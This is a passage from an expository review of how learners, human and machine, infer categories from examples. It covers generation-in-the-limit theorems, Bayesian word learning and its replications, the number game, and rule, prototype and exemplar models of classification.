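Judging what someone else has produced is harder. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) treat the true statements as the target and ask whether a program can learn to tell if a language model's outputs all belong to it. They proved that from positive examples alone this is possible for exactly the classes that are identifiable. A judge would make identification possible because the learner could use it to test each candidate as if it were a set of outputs, then name the first candidate that both lies inside the target and contains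 all the examples.

If a learner also gets false statements labelled as false, it can learn to judge whether statements are true for every countable class. Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training language models on human feedback about wrong answers. They also cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on sentences labelled true or false detected errors far better than methods based on a model's probabilities. But that classifier also had access to the model's internal activity, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

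One of their illustrations seems to be a slip. They say no judge exists for the class made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the number 2 is a tell-tale for the even numbers, and a learner can identify any category in this class by taking the greatest common divisor of its examples.

### What later work adds

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees that generation is possible in principle, but puts no limit on how many examples a learner might need. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) studies that number for learners with a finite number of candidate categories. If two infinite categories share exactly 1,000 members, a learner that has seen only those 1,000 can't know what to produce next. In general, the learner needs one more example than the largest finite overlap among any of its candidates. For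 regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, that number can grow double-exponentially with the number of candidates, so a learner may need impractically many examples. For context-free languages, a richer type that includes nested brackets, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number for every pair of candidates.

A learner that can ask questions needs fewer examples. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026), the learner may ask whether an instance belongs to the target, and a "no" gives it a negative example. For a finite class, asking *f* questions gives a guarantee as good as removing *f* candidates from the class, for the worst choice of which candidates remain. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a paper on noise, loss and feedback, shows that unlimited questions let a learner generate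 from some classes where it would fail with positive examples alone. These classes are too large for even an infinite numbered list, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method already handles every class that can be listed, using only positive examples.

A learner that accepts some mistakes doesn't always gain wider coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for any error rate above zero and any coverage up to one half, there is a class where a learner can achieve both but can't improve either, even by letting the other get worse.

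It can also matter which examples a learner remembers. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, measured how much of the target a learner can be sure of covering repeatedly. With five candidate targets and no memory, it can be sure of at most one sixth. Remembering the last thousand examples doesn't improve this guarantee, because an opponent can put long runs of uninformative examples between the useful ones. If the learner chooses which examples to keep, keeping one raises the guarantee to a third, keeping two to a half, and keeping three to the whole target.

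### Pairs that differ

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a weaker kind of negative information. The learner gets pairs of instances and knows that exactly one in each pair belongs to the category, but not which one. Every member of the category appears in some pair. People collect such labels when labels for individual items are sensitive or expensive.

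If the candidates are "horse" and "cow" and every pair contains one of each, the learner cannot tell from the pairs which is the target, although a single positive example would settle it. When the candidates are nested, such as "Arabian horse", "horse" and "hoofed animal", a pair can be more useful than a positive example. If the learner knows that exactly one of a Shire and a cow belongs to the target category, the target must be "horse", because "Arabian horse" excludes both animals and "hoofed animal" includes both. A Shire labelled as positive would not have ruled out "hoofed animal".

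As long as the data contain no errors, positive examples are better than pairs overall. Li and colleagues proved that every class a learner can identify from pairs can also be identified from positive examples, but not the reverse. Learning from pairs requires Angluin's tell-tales, and it also requires that any two candidates share a member and together cover every possible instance, unless one contains the other. "Horse" and "cow" do neither, and the same is true of most everyday categories, so a child could not learn many words from such pairs of examples alone.

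Errors can reverse the order, making pairs of one positive and one negative example more useful than positive examples alone. Suppose each candidate includes every instance except one. If even one positive example may be wrong, a stream that shows every instance fits all the candidates equally well, so the learner can't tell which is right. Every correct pair, however, contains the excluded instance, so the learner can find it by counting how many pairs each instance is missing from. This works for any finite number of wrong pairs.

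### Zebras, teapots and near misses

A negative example helps only if it rules out a meaning that still fits the earlier examples. Suppose a child has heard someone call one Arabian a horse and is considering five meanings: Arabian horse, horse, member of the horse family, hoofed animal, and animal. Hearing that a teapot isn't a horse rules out none of them. Hearing that a cow isn't a horse rules out the last two, and hearing that a zebra isn't a horse rules out the last three. If, after the zebra, she hears someone call a Shire a horse, that rules out "Arabian horse" and leaves only "horse".

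Gold's informant eventually labels everything, including zebras, but it may label a million things like teapots first. Most things in the world are as easy to tell from horses as teapots are, so a learner will get very little information from random negative examples about where horses end and zebras begin.

Winston built his toy-block program around carefully chosen negative examples, which he called near misses. The program, described in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, turned a line drawing into a network of parts and relations, such as one block supporting another. Its best-known task was learning what an arch is. It took its initial definition from an example with two upright blocks and a third lying across them. The teacher then showed it the same blocks with the third on the ground and said this was not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions and inferred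 that the uprights *must* support the top block. It learned from a near miss with touching uprights that they must *not* touch, and from a second arch, with a wedge on top, that the top need not be a brick.

Murdock (1997), summarising Winston's work, says that each example differs from the program's current description in exactly one relevant feature. If a scene differed in five ways, the program couldn't determine which difference stopped it from being an arch. Bruner's careful card players changed one attribute at a time for the same reason. But they chose their own cards, whereas Winston's program depended on a teacher who already knew what an arch was and which features the program could describe. A near miss can also make the learned rule too strict. A program of this sort that learned from a horse and a zebra might conclude that a horse must not have stripes, and would then reject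 a horse with stripes painted on it.

Over half of the people in Lyle's card study collected positive examples rather than negative ones, which may have been sensible. If a player picks a card that shares only its colour with the opening card, a positive answer means the rule must be the colour, while a negative answer rules out only one of the fifteen possible rules. Sixteen of the 81 cards share nothing with the opening card, so they are certain to be negative and rule out nothing. Lyle's result shows only that many people preferred positive examples in a task where these can be more informative, not that people are bad at using negative ones.

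Researchers disagree about how much children learn from negative examples of grammar. Charikar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that adults rarely correct children's ungrammatical sentences, and that children often don't take in the corrections they get. Flammarion and colleagues describe as contentious the claim that children learn from positive examples alone, and cite 2003 work by Chouinard and Clark arguing that parents do provide negative ones. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has suggested that a child could get negative examples indirectly, by predicting what adults will say next and treating a failed prediction as a sign that her grammar is wrong.

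Johnson replies that Gold's theorem also covers learners who do this, since an opponent could still choose sentences that mislead them. But he also argues that the theorem has little bearing on real children, who don't face such opponents. They only need to learn from normal surroundings and end up with nearly the same language as everyone else. They also have limited time, about 4.3 million sentences' worth by one estimate he cites, while Gold's learner has no time limit.

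Children may get useful negative examples more easily for words like "horse" than for grammar. When a child calls a cow a horse, her mistake picks out a near miss, and an adult who answers "That's a cow" labels it. She still has to assume that a cow can't also be a horse. The same assumption would be wrong for "Arabian" and "horse", because an Arabian is a horse.

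## How can three examples be enough?

In Gold's model of learning, an opponent can show the learner a thousand Arabians before the first Shire. Parents don't choose examples like that. If a word means "horse", a child will usually hear it used for several breeds. So if she hears a new word three times, each time for an Arabian, she has some reason to think it means only Arabians. A learner that can only keep or discard candidate meanings, like Mitchell's program, can't use this clue, because the second and third Arabians rule out nothing that the first didn't.

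In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum proposed that people instead give each candidate meaning a probability and revise it with every example. On this account, a few positive examples can be enough if the learner makes an assumption about how someone chose them.

### Three Arabians

Each candidate meaning starts with a prior probability, which is how plausible the learner finds it before seeing any examples. Its likelihood is the probability of getting these particular examples if that meaning is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, then divides by the total for all candidates so that the results add up to 1:

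*P*(*h* | *X*) = *P*(*X* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*X* | *h*′) *P*(*h*′)

Here *h* is a candidate, *X* stands for the examples, and the sum runs over every candidate *h*′. The result is the posterior probability of *h*.

Xu and Tenenbaum assume that someone picks the examples at random from the category, possibly picking the same one twice. In a category with *K* members, each member has a 1/*K* chance of being the next example, so a particular series of *n* examples has a probability of 1/*K*^*n*. If any example lies outside the category, that probability is zero. Each example that fits both a smaller and a larger category therefore makes the smaller one more probable relative to the larger. This is called the size principle.

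Suppose a farm has eight hoofed animals: two Arabians, two Shires and four cows. A visitor hears someone use a new word for an Arabian and considers three meanings equally plausible at first.

| Candidate meaning | Animals on the farm | Likelihood of one Arabian | Probability after one Arabian | Probability after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabian horse | 2 | 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Horse | 4 | 1/4 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
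| Hoofed animal | 8 | 1/8 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The three likelihoods add up to 7/8, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities after one Arabian. After three Arabians, the likelihoods are 1/8, 1/64 and 1/512. "Horse" covers twice as many animals as "Arabian horse", so each example doubles the odds of "Arabian horse" over "horse". The odds are 2 to 1 after the first example and 8 to 1 after the third.

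To estimate the chance that the word also covers a Shire, the visitor adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include Shires, here "horse" and "hoofed animal", rather than settling on one meaning. That chance falls from 0.43 after one Arabian to 0.12 after three, although nobody has given her a negative example. For a cow, it falls from 0.14 to 0.01. If the third animal had been a Shire, the probability of "Arabian horse" would have dropped to zero and that of "horse" would have risen to 0.89.

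Under the subset principle, she would have guessed "Arabian horse" after the first example and kept that guess. Under the size principle, each example also counts most towards that meaning, but she is unsure at first, and how unsure depends on the priors. If she thinks from the start that a new word is four times as likely to mean "horse" as either of the other two meanings, the chance that it covers a Shire is 0.69 after one Arabian and 0.34 after three.

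The priors also have to exclude most of the possible categories. Eight animals form 255 different groups of one or more. If the visitor gives all of these the same prior, the most probable group after any examples is the one that contains only those examples, as Xu and Tenenbaum point out. Averaging over all the groups doesn't help, because after one Arabian, every other animal on the farm has the same 43% chance of belonging, whether it is the second Arabian or a cow. This is close to the tie that Mitchell's learner without a bias reaches, and the size principle doesn't break it.

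### Dalmatians and green peppers

To test the account, Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to help a puppet who spoke a different language. They used 45 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A student might see one Dalmatian labelled "fep", then have to pick out the other feps from 24 test photographs, which included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. In other trials the student saw three feps, which might be three Dalmatians, three kinds of dog or three kinds of animal.

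After one example, students chose 76% of the test items that matched it at the basic level, psychologists' term for the level of everyday words like "dog" and "pepper". After three examples of the same narrow type, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of the basic-level matches but still chose about 95% of the items of the narrow type. After three different dogs, they chose 91% of the basic-level matches, and after three different animals, they chose most of the other animals too.

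Xu and Tenenbaum then tried the task on two groups of 36 children aged three to five, using toys instead of photographs. The first group chose freely from all 24 toys. Their answers were noisy, but the share of basic-level toys they chose fell from 31% after one example to 13% after three. In the second group, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked "Is this a fep?" The share fell from 40% after one example to 6% after three.

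The second experiment also tested a simpler explanation, that children just count how often they hear a word together with a feature. The experimenter labelled a single toy three times for some children and three toys once each for others, so all the children heard the word three times. Those who saw three different toys narrowed the word's meaning more than those who saw one. The children were less willing than the adults to extend a word from one example to the basic level, so adults may have learned their preference for that level from experience with words.

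The model's close fit to these answers is less impressive than the answers themselves. After the word task, Xu and Tenenbaum told the students to rate how similar pairs of the objects were, using the same aspects that had mattered to them when choosing feps. They then built the model's candidate meanings from those ratings. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) explains that the model also has an adjustable preference for the basic level, set to whatever value fits best. For 15 animal toys, its candidate meanings are 12 groups out of more than 30,000 possible ones, so much of the narrowing happens before the first example is given.

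### Who chose the examples

The size principle assumes that the examples are drawn from the category. Suppose the visitor instead points at animals herself and asks whether the word applies. If she points at three Arabians, she should expect three "yes" answers whichever of the three meanings is right. Each meaning therefore keeps its prior probability of one third, and the chance that the word covers a Shire stays at two thirds.

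Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a second study the same year. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked three examples. In the other, the teacher labelled one object and the learner picked two more, both correctly. Both groups ended up with three examples of the same narrow type, but learners who had picked two of them themselves gave the word a broader meaning. Only 14 adults and 24 children took part.

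Lewis and Frank reported five attempts to repeat Xu and Tenenbaum's study, four of them online, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016). They recruited 1,185 people and could use the answers of 803. All five attempts found a difference in the predicted direction, but it was statistically clear in only two. Pooled with the original results, the difference was 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the 1.49 that Xu and Tenenbaum found in adults. The original sample was so small that its margin of error ran from 0.01 to 2.97, so the two estimates don't conflict. People seem to take account of who chose the examples, but less than the first study suggested.

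Lewis and Frank mention a related finding that children who watched a knowledgeable teacher demonstrate a toy's function later discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw the same thing happen by accident. If a teacher shows only one function, a child can reasonably suspect that there are no others.

### Order, timing and what children already know

In 2011, John Spencer and colleagues challenged the main finding. When they showed the three examples one at a time, each for a second, people no longer narrowed the word's meaning, and if anything they broadened it. Spencer's team suggested that people who see three Dalmatians side by side notice and remember what the dogs share. That would explain the original result without assuming that people reason about probabilities.

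Later experiments didn't support this explanation. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, found the narrowing whether people saw the examples together or one at a time. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 people each and reproduced both Xu and Tenenbaum's result and Spencer's. The results differed because of the order of the trials. The narrowing was strong with either timing if people saw single examples first. It disappeared or reversed if they saw the sets of three first, as they had in Spencer's main experiments.

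Lewis and Frank think that someone who has already seen three green peppers treats a single green pepper shown later as a fourth example, and so gives its word a narrow meaning too. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain their finding that the order had the same effect when the later pepper came with a different word. They suggest that people may not have paid much attention to the words.

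Timing does have some effect. Caplan (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Word learning as category formation* and found that people generalise more broadly when they see examples one at a time than when they see them together, however many they see. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in both cases, so the model cannot explain this. Caplan also notes that Spencer's team found no significant change when they doubled the number of examples from three to six. In the farm example, three more Arabians would reduce the model's probability that the word covers a Shire from 12% to 2%.

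In Caplan's model, the learner builds one meaning from whichever features she happens to notice and changes it only as needed, rather than comparing a list of meanings. If she sees three Dalmatians together, she has three chances to notice the spots before she forms her first guess, so the guess is narrower. If she sees them one at a time, she forms a guess from the first dog, and the later ones change it little. The model explains why both the number of examples and their timing matter, without requiring the learner to calculate probabilities. Xu and Tenenbaum's model could still be right about what a good learner should conclude, since they never meant it to describe the mental steps.

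Outside the laboratory, examples of a word often come hours or days apart. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell showed adults the examples in separate situations and found little sign that the adults narrowed the word's meaning, even after five Dalmatians. *Spotting Dalmatians* reports a similar experiment with 32 children aged three to five, who reached narrow meanings only when the words they were learning contrasted at that level. For instance, one word might be for Dalmatians and another for a different breed, so that the second worked much like a negative example for the first.

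Jenkins and colleagues found a more direct problem for the model. The model predicts that narrowing should increase as children learn more categories, because a child who doesn't distinguish Labradors from other dogs can't suspect that a word means only Labradors. They repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment with 41 children and asked the parents which categories each child knew. Children who knew fewer categories accepted 26% of the basic-level toys after one example and none after three. Those who knew more showed no difference between one example and three. A second experiment, with coloured tape on some of the toys to make it obvious that they were separate objects, gave the same pattern. Each comparison involved only about ten children per group, but both results were the opposite of what the model predicts.

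These experiments show that people can narrow a word's meaning from three positive examples when a teacher picks the examples and presents them close together. The experiments are much weaker evidence that children learn words like "Dalmatian" this way in everyday life.

### The number game

Tenenbaum had already used the same mathematics in the late 1990s for a task called the number game. A hidden computer program produces certain numbers between 1 and 100, and people see a few of them and judge which others it would produce. Almost any number seems possible to people who have seen only 60. Most people expect 20 but not 53 after seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, and the reverse after seeing 60, 52, 57 and 55.

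The size principle explains the first of these patterns well. The numbers 60, 80, 10 and 30 are all multiples of ten and all even. There are 10 multiples of ten up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so the likelihood of the four examples is 1/10⁴ under "multiples of ten" and 1/50⁴ under "even numbers", a ratio of 625 to 1. The second set fits no simple arithmetical rule, so a range such as "50 to 60" is the best remaining candidate.

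Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, measured how closely Tenenbaum's model matches people. The model has 5,084 candidates, which are either mathematical rules or ranges of numbers. For 51 sets of examples, the researchers compared the model's probability for each number from 1 to 100 with the share of people who said yes to that number. The correlation was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match.

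Lake and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate the Bayesian model on 100,000 artificial games, and trained it further on people's answers to other sets of numbers. Its answers had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers on the 51 sets. A network trained only on the human answers reached 0.54, so the Bayesian model was a useful starting point when human data was scarce. They don't claim that people acquire their expectations in these two stages.

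The Bayesian model goes wrong on the numbers 66 and 78. It gives "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05, because there are 16 multiples of six and 50 even numbers. People mostly overlook "multiples of six" or find it unconvincing. The trained network's answers fit "even numbers" best, though the network also gives some weight to "numbers ending in 6", a rule that 78 breaks. Changing the Bayesian model's priors to suit people raised its correlation only to 0.67. The correlation reached 0.78 when Lake and colleagues also let the model change how probable each number was under each rule. Much of the mismatch probably comes from the assumption that the program picks evenly from all the numbers its rule allows.

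*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* points to the same conclusion. It scores the difference between a model's answers and people's from 0 (identical) to 1. The standard Bayesian model scored 0.36, and a version that ignores the size of each category did slightly better, at 0.33. A version that picked the single most probable rule did much worse, at 0.60. In this game, averaging over candidate rules seems to matter more for matching people's answers than the size principle does.

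That study, from December 2025, mainly compared people with language models. When given only one number, OpenAI's o1-mini rarely generalised beyond it, whereas people generalised both to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a rule with it. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's were. It relied almost entirely on mathematical rules and made little use of how close the numbers were to each other. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalised less well and less systematically. All four models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

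### Fodor's objection

In all these experiments, the learner's hypotheses included the right answer from the start. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that this is true of any account on which people learn concepts by testing hypotheses. To test whether "fep" means horse, a learner must already have a way of representing horses, but that is the concept she was supposed to be learning. Fodor concluded that she can learn from the examples only which of her existing concepts goes with the word, and that most of our basic concepts must be innate.

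The objection describes the Dalmatian experiments quite accurately. Lewis and Frank say such work studies a simplified puzzle, in which learners match labels to concepts they already know. Xu and Tenenbaum also limit their claim to a word's extension, the set of things it applies to. They warn that a few examples may not be enough to grasp other parts of its meaning, such as what makes something a member of the category.

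The usual answer is that a learner can build hypotheses from simpler parts. The program in the tagged-horse example started with four features and the ability to combine them, so it didn't need to be given the concept "hoofed, maned and unstriped". Lake and colleagues use a much richer system for a task in which people learn rules about coloured shapes. Its parts include colours, shapes, sizes, "and", "or", "not" and "for all". A small grammar combines these into rules, and shorter rules get higher priors. Such a system can produce "the only blue or green object in the set" without storing it in advance.

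Fodor replied that hardly any everyday word has a definition made of simpler parts. "Horse" is a good example, since a polo pony with a shaved mane is still a horse. He also argued that a learner who builds a rule from parts she already has could have expressed that rule all along, so learning hasn't increased what she can think.

Fodor's second answer seems weaker. Someone who knows the ten digits can write any whole number without having thought of it before. Similarly, a rule that a learner could build but hasn't built plays no part in how she sorts or reasons. Examples can lead her to build it, which is a real change, even if it is less than Fodor wanted from learning. His first answer is harder to counter, because it leaves open whether any combination of simple features amounts to the concept of a horse.

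We still need to explain where the simple parts and the rules for combining them come from. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, accept that some constraints on what a learner considers must be innate, but argue that she can learn others by applying Bayes' rule at a more general level. For example, a child who has found that "cup", "ball" and "spoon" each name objects of a particular shape can infer that the next object name she learns will probably do the same. Her prior for the new word then comes partly from examples of the old ones, though she must already be able to notice shape.

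## Do people store a rule, an average or the examples themselves?

Someone who can recognise a new horse must have kept something from the horses she has already seen. It could be a rule, such as "hoofed, maned and unstriped". It could be an average horse, which psychologists call a prototype, that she compares new animals with. Or she may remember many individual horses, called exemplars, and check whether a new animal looks like them. Xu and Tenenbaum's model of word learning doesn't specify which of these people use.

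### Rules

On the classical view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. Levering and Kurtz give the example of a grandmother, who must be female and have grandchildren. Margolis and Laurence explain that, on this view, learning a concept means assembling it from simpler ones.

The view that people store a rule has few supporters today, largely because most everyday words don't seem to have definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was games. Chess has a winner, but nobody can win the game a child plays by throwing a ball against a wall. Card games, ball games and board games overlap in many ways, yet it is hard to find anything that all games share and other activities lack. Wittgenstein compared these overlaps to the resemblance between members of a family.

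People learn rules when there is a rule to find. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins ran what is still the standard test. *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996) describes it in detail. The test uses eight items, each black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. The experimenter puts four in category A and four in category B. The learner sorts the items one at a time and hears the right answer after each. The 70 ways to choose the four items for A fall into six types of problem.

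| Type | An example of category A | Assignments of this type |
|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 6 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 6 |
| III | Large squares and small black shapes | 24 |
| IV | Anything with at least two of: square, black, large | 8 |
| V | Squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | 24 |
| VI | Anything with exactly one or all three of: square, black, large | 2 |

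People learned type I fastest, then type II, then types III, IV and V at about the same speed, and type VI last. Nosofsky and colleagues found the same order when they repeated the study in 1994. The order roughly matches the number of features a rule has to mention, which is one for type I, two for type II and three for the rest, with the rule for type VI close to a plain list of the examples. The gap between type II and types III to V is the least certain part of the order, because Lake and colleagues describe types II to V as about equally hard.

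A rule gives a sharp boundary. If animals are plotted by height and weight, the rule "taller than 140 cm and lighter than 650 kg" marks off a rectangular corner of the graph, and every animal inside it is equally a horse. Which categories a rule learner can learn depends on how its rules can combine conditions. If it can join them only with "and", it can't express type II. If it can also use "or", it can describe any of the 70 categories by listing the members, but this is just memorising, and a list of known games wouldn't help anyone recognise a new one.

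### Prototypes

In *Family Resemblances*, Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) made Wittgenstein's suggestion measurable. They took 20 items from each of six categories, including fruit, vehicles and furniture, and asked 400 students to list the attributes of some of them. They then counted how many of the 20 items in a category had each attribute. An item's score was the sum of the counts for its attributes, so an item scored highly if it shared many attributes with the rest of its category.

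The scores closely matched earlier ratings of how well each item fitted people's idea of the category, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four categories had only one attribute that all 20 items shared, and two had none. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel so sure a definition exists because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

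These facts describe how categories are organised, but they don't show what people store. Michael Posner and Steven Keele published more direct evidence in 1968, from an experiment with dot patterns described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They began with an arrangement of dots for each category, such as a triangle, and made training patterns by moving each dot at random. People learned to sort the distorted patterns without seeing the originals. When tested, they sorted the originals better than new distortions, and almost as well as the distortions they had trained on. It looked as if they had worked out the average and stored it.

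In the simplest prototype model, the learner averages the members of each category and puts a new item in the category whose average is nearer. Suppose weight is the only feature, and the riding horses someone has seen average 500 kg and the dairy cows 680 kg. The boundary between the categories is then halfway, at 590 kg. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with three it is a flat surface, as long as the learner gives each feature the same importance for both categories.

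Such a learner has trouble with unusual members. If it has seen twenty riding horses and then meets a 950 kg Shire, its average weight for horses rises only to about 521 kg and the boundary to about 601 kg, so it still classifies the Shire as a cow.

A learner that stores only averages cannot learn some categories. In type II, category A contains black squares and white triangles. Half its members are black, half are square and half are large. The same is true of category B, so the two averages are identical and the learner can only guess. A flat boundary can separate the two categories only in types I and IV, which make up 14 of the 70 assignments. People can learn the other types, sometimes quite quickly. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) point out that prototype models add up the evidence from each feature separately, but in type II, which logicians call "exclusive or", no single feature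 is evidence for either category.

### Exemplars

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify new items from stored examples alone. In their account, a new item brings similar examples to mind, along with their category labels. In their best-known design, people learned nine items with four two-valued features, such as colour and shape. With each feature written as 1 or 0, category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000.

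The most typical A would be 1111. Item 1110 matches it on three features and item 1010 on only two, so a prototype learner should find 1110 easier. But 1010 differs in just one feature from two other items in A and from none in B, while 1110 differs in just one feature from one other item in A and from two in B. People made fewer mistakes on 1010, as the exemplar account predicts.

Robert Nosofsky extended this idea in the 1980s into the generalised context model, which is still the standard exemplar model. As *The generalized context model* (2012) puts it, people store individual examples and classify objects by their similarity to them. The probability of calling a new animal *x* a horse, when the choice is between horse and cow, is

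*P*(horse | *x*) = *S*(horses) / (*S*(horses) + *S*(cows)),

where *S*(horses) is the sum of *x*'s similarities to all the stored horses, and *S*(cows) is the same sum for the cows. The similarity of *x* to a stored animal *y* falls off exponentially with the distance between them:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* · *d*(*x*, *y*)), with *d*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ₖ |*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ|.

The distance is the sum of the differences on each feature *k*, each multiplied by the attention *w*ₖ the learner gives that feature. The number *c* sets how sharply similarity falls as distance grows. For features that people don't easily separate, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, the model uses ordinary straight-line distance instead.

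Suppose *c* is 1 and a learner remembers two horses, at distances 1 and 2 from the new animal, and two cows, at distances 2 and 3. The horses contribute exp(−1) + exp(−2) = 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503. The cows contribute exp(−2) + exp(−3) = 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.185. The probability of "horse" is therefore 0.503/(0.503 + 0.185), or 0.73. If *c* is 2, so that distant examples count for less, the probability rises to 0.88.

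The same arithmetic can reproduce Posner and Keele's result without any stored average. For example, four training patterns could lie at equal distances around a centre, at the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With straight-line distance and *c* at 1, the total similarity to the four is 1.62 for a training pattern, 1.47 for the centre, and 1.25 for a new pattern that is as far from the centre as they are but halfway between two of them. People's performance followed the same order. The average is easy to recognise because it is fairly close to all the remembered patterns.

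An exemplar learner's category boundary can curve and enclose separate regions. A learner that has stored one Shire will accept another animal much like it, however many riding horses it has seen. With a large enough *c*, an exemplar learner can fit any labelling of examples that differ from each other, including type VI.

The exemplar model can still misclassify new items. Suppose a learner has stored every whole number from 1 to 100 except 57, each labelled odd or even, and compares numbers only by size. The nearest neighbours of 57 are 56 and 58, which are both even, so with *c* at 1 the model gives a probability of only 0.27 that 57 is odd. The learner needs a better feature, such as the last digit, but the model doesn't explain how a learner finds one.

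### What attention adds

Without the attention weights, the exemplar model gets Shepard's order of difficulty wrong. Suppose each difference in shape, colour or size adds 2 to the distance between two items. Once all eight items are stored, the average probability of a correct answer is 79% for type II and 84% for type IV, so type II should be harder. But size is irrelevant in type II. If the learner shifts all its attention from size to shape and colour in equal parts, each difference in those features adds 3, and the probability for type II rises to 91%. Ignoring a feature doesn't help in the same way in type IV, because all three matter equally.

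Nosofsky and Palmeri tested a prediction that follows from this. People can easily attend to an object's shape and ignore its size, but they find it hard to attend to a colour's brightness and ignore its saturation. If the advantage of type II comes from attention, it should disappear when the eight items are patches of colour that differ in hue, brightness and saturation.

Each of the six types was given to 48 students, 288 in all, using coloured patches. From easiest to hardest, the order was now I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Type II was clearly harder than types III and IV, but not clearly harder than type V. An exemplar model that can learn where to direct its attention predicted this order exactly, and it fitted best when its attention-learning rate was zero. *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005) also found that type II lost its advantage over type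 IV when the items were harder to analyse into features.

The reversal is impressive because the exemplar model predicted it in advance, but it isn't decisive evidence against rules. Someone who can't pick out a colour's saturation can't easily form a rule about it, so a rule theorist could also expect type II to become harder. Nosofsky and Palmeri add that people learned everything more slowly with the colours, and that some other difference between the experiments might have contributed to the reversal.

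### The odd-number objection

Much of the early evidence for prototypes came from ratings of typicality. For example, people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) studied categories that do have definitions (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures), along with the usual fruits and vehicles.

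People gave graded ratings to the members of every category Armstrong and colleagues tested. They rated 3 as a better odd number than 57, although both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. They were also faster to confirm that better examples belonged to a category. In a third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked people whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. People said it wasn't for odd numbers, but then rated some odd numbers as better than others.

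People rate some members of a category as better examples than others even when they know its definition, so these ratings can't show that a concept is a prototype. Armstrong and colleagues outline a possible explanation in which a concept has a core, such as the definition of an odd number, and a separate procedure for identifying members quickly. Typicality would then reflect only the procedure. But they doubt that lists of features are rich enough to describe mental categories in general.

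James Hampton, a defender of prototypes, largely accepts the point about ratings. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, he says that people asked to rank examples will use whatever differences they can find. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it resembles other names more. He also notes that Rosch herself warned in 1978 against confusing typicality effects with a theory of what people store, and that she doubted that concepts really are prototypes.

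Hampton argues that better evidence comes from how people sort things. For everyday categories, people disagree about borderline cases and change their minds up to 25% of the time when asked again weeks later. How often they accept an item as a member depends closely on how typical it is. To separate typicality from how readily an item comes to mind, Hampton compared typical birds such as doves and nightingales with untypical ones such as penguins and emus, matched for how often people name them when listing birds. People were slower to classify the untypical birds, and the gap widened when the non-birds included similar animals such as bats. The effect of how readily people name a bird didn't grow in this way.

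Typicality can affect how people sort items even when the category has a definition. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (Lupyan, 2013) reports that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, and that many reject triangles whose sides all differ in length. People made such mistakes without time pressure, including people who could state the definition correctly. This weakens the idea that people sort by the definition whenever they have time. But these answers are mistakes because of the definition, so an account of how people sort numbers isn't a complete account of what "odd" means.

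There is a similar disagreement about combined concepts. Hampton found that people say a tent is not a dwelling, but also that it is a dwelling that is not a building. No fixed set of dwellings allows both answers, and he takes this as evidence that people combine prototypes. Fodor started from the same kind of mismatch but concluded that concepts can't be prototypes, because thoughts get their meaning from the concepts that make them up and prototypes don't combine in the way this requires. Hampton's findings seem to describe people's judgments well, while Fodor's argument is about what makes logical thinking possible. Both could be right if people have prototypes but their concepts are something else.

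### Mixtures and natural images

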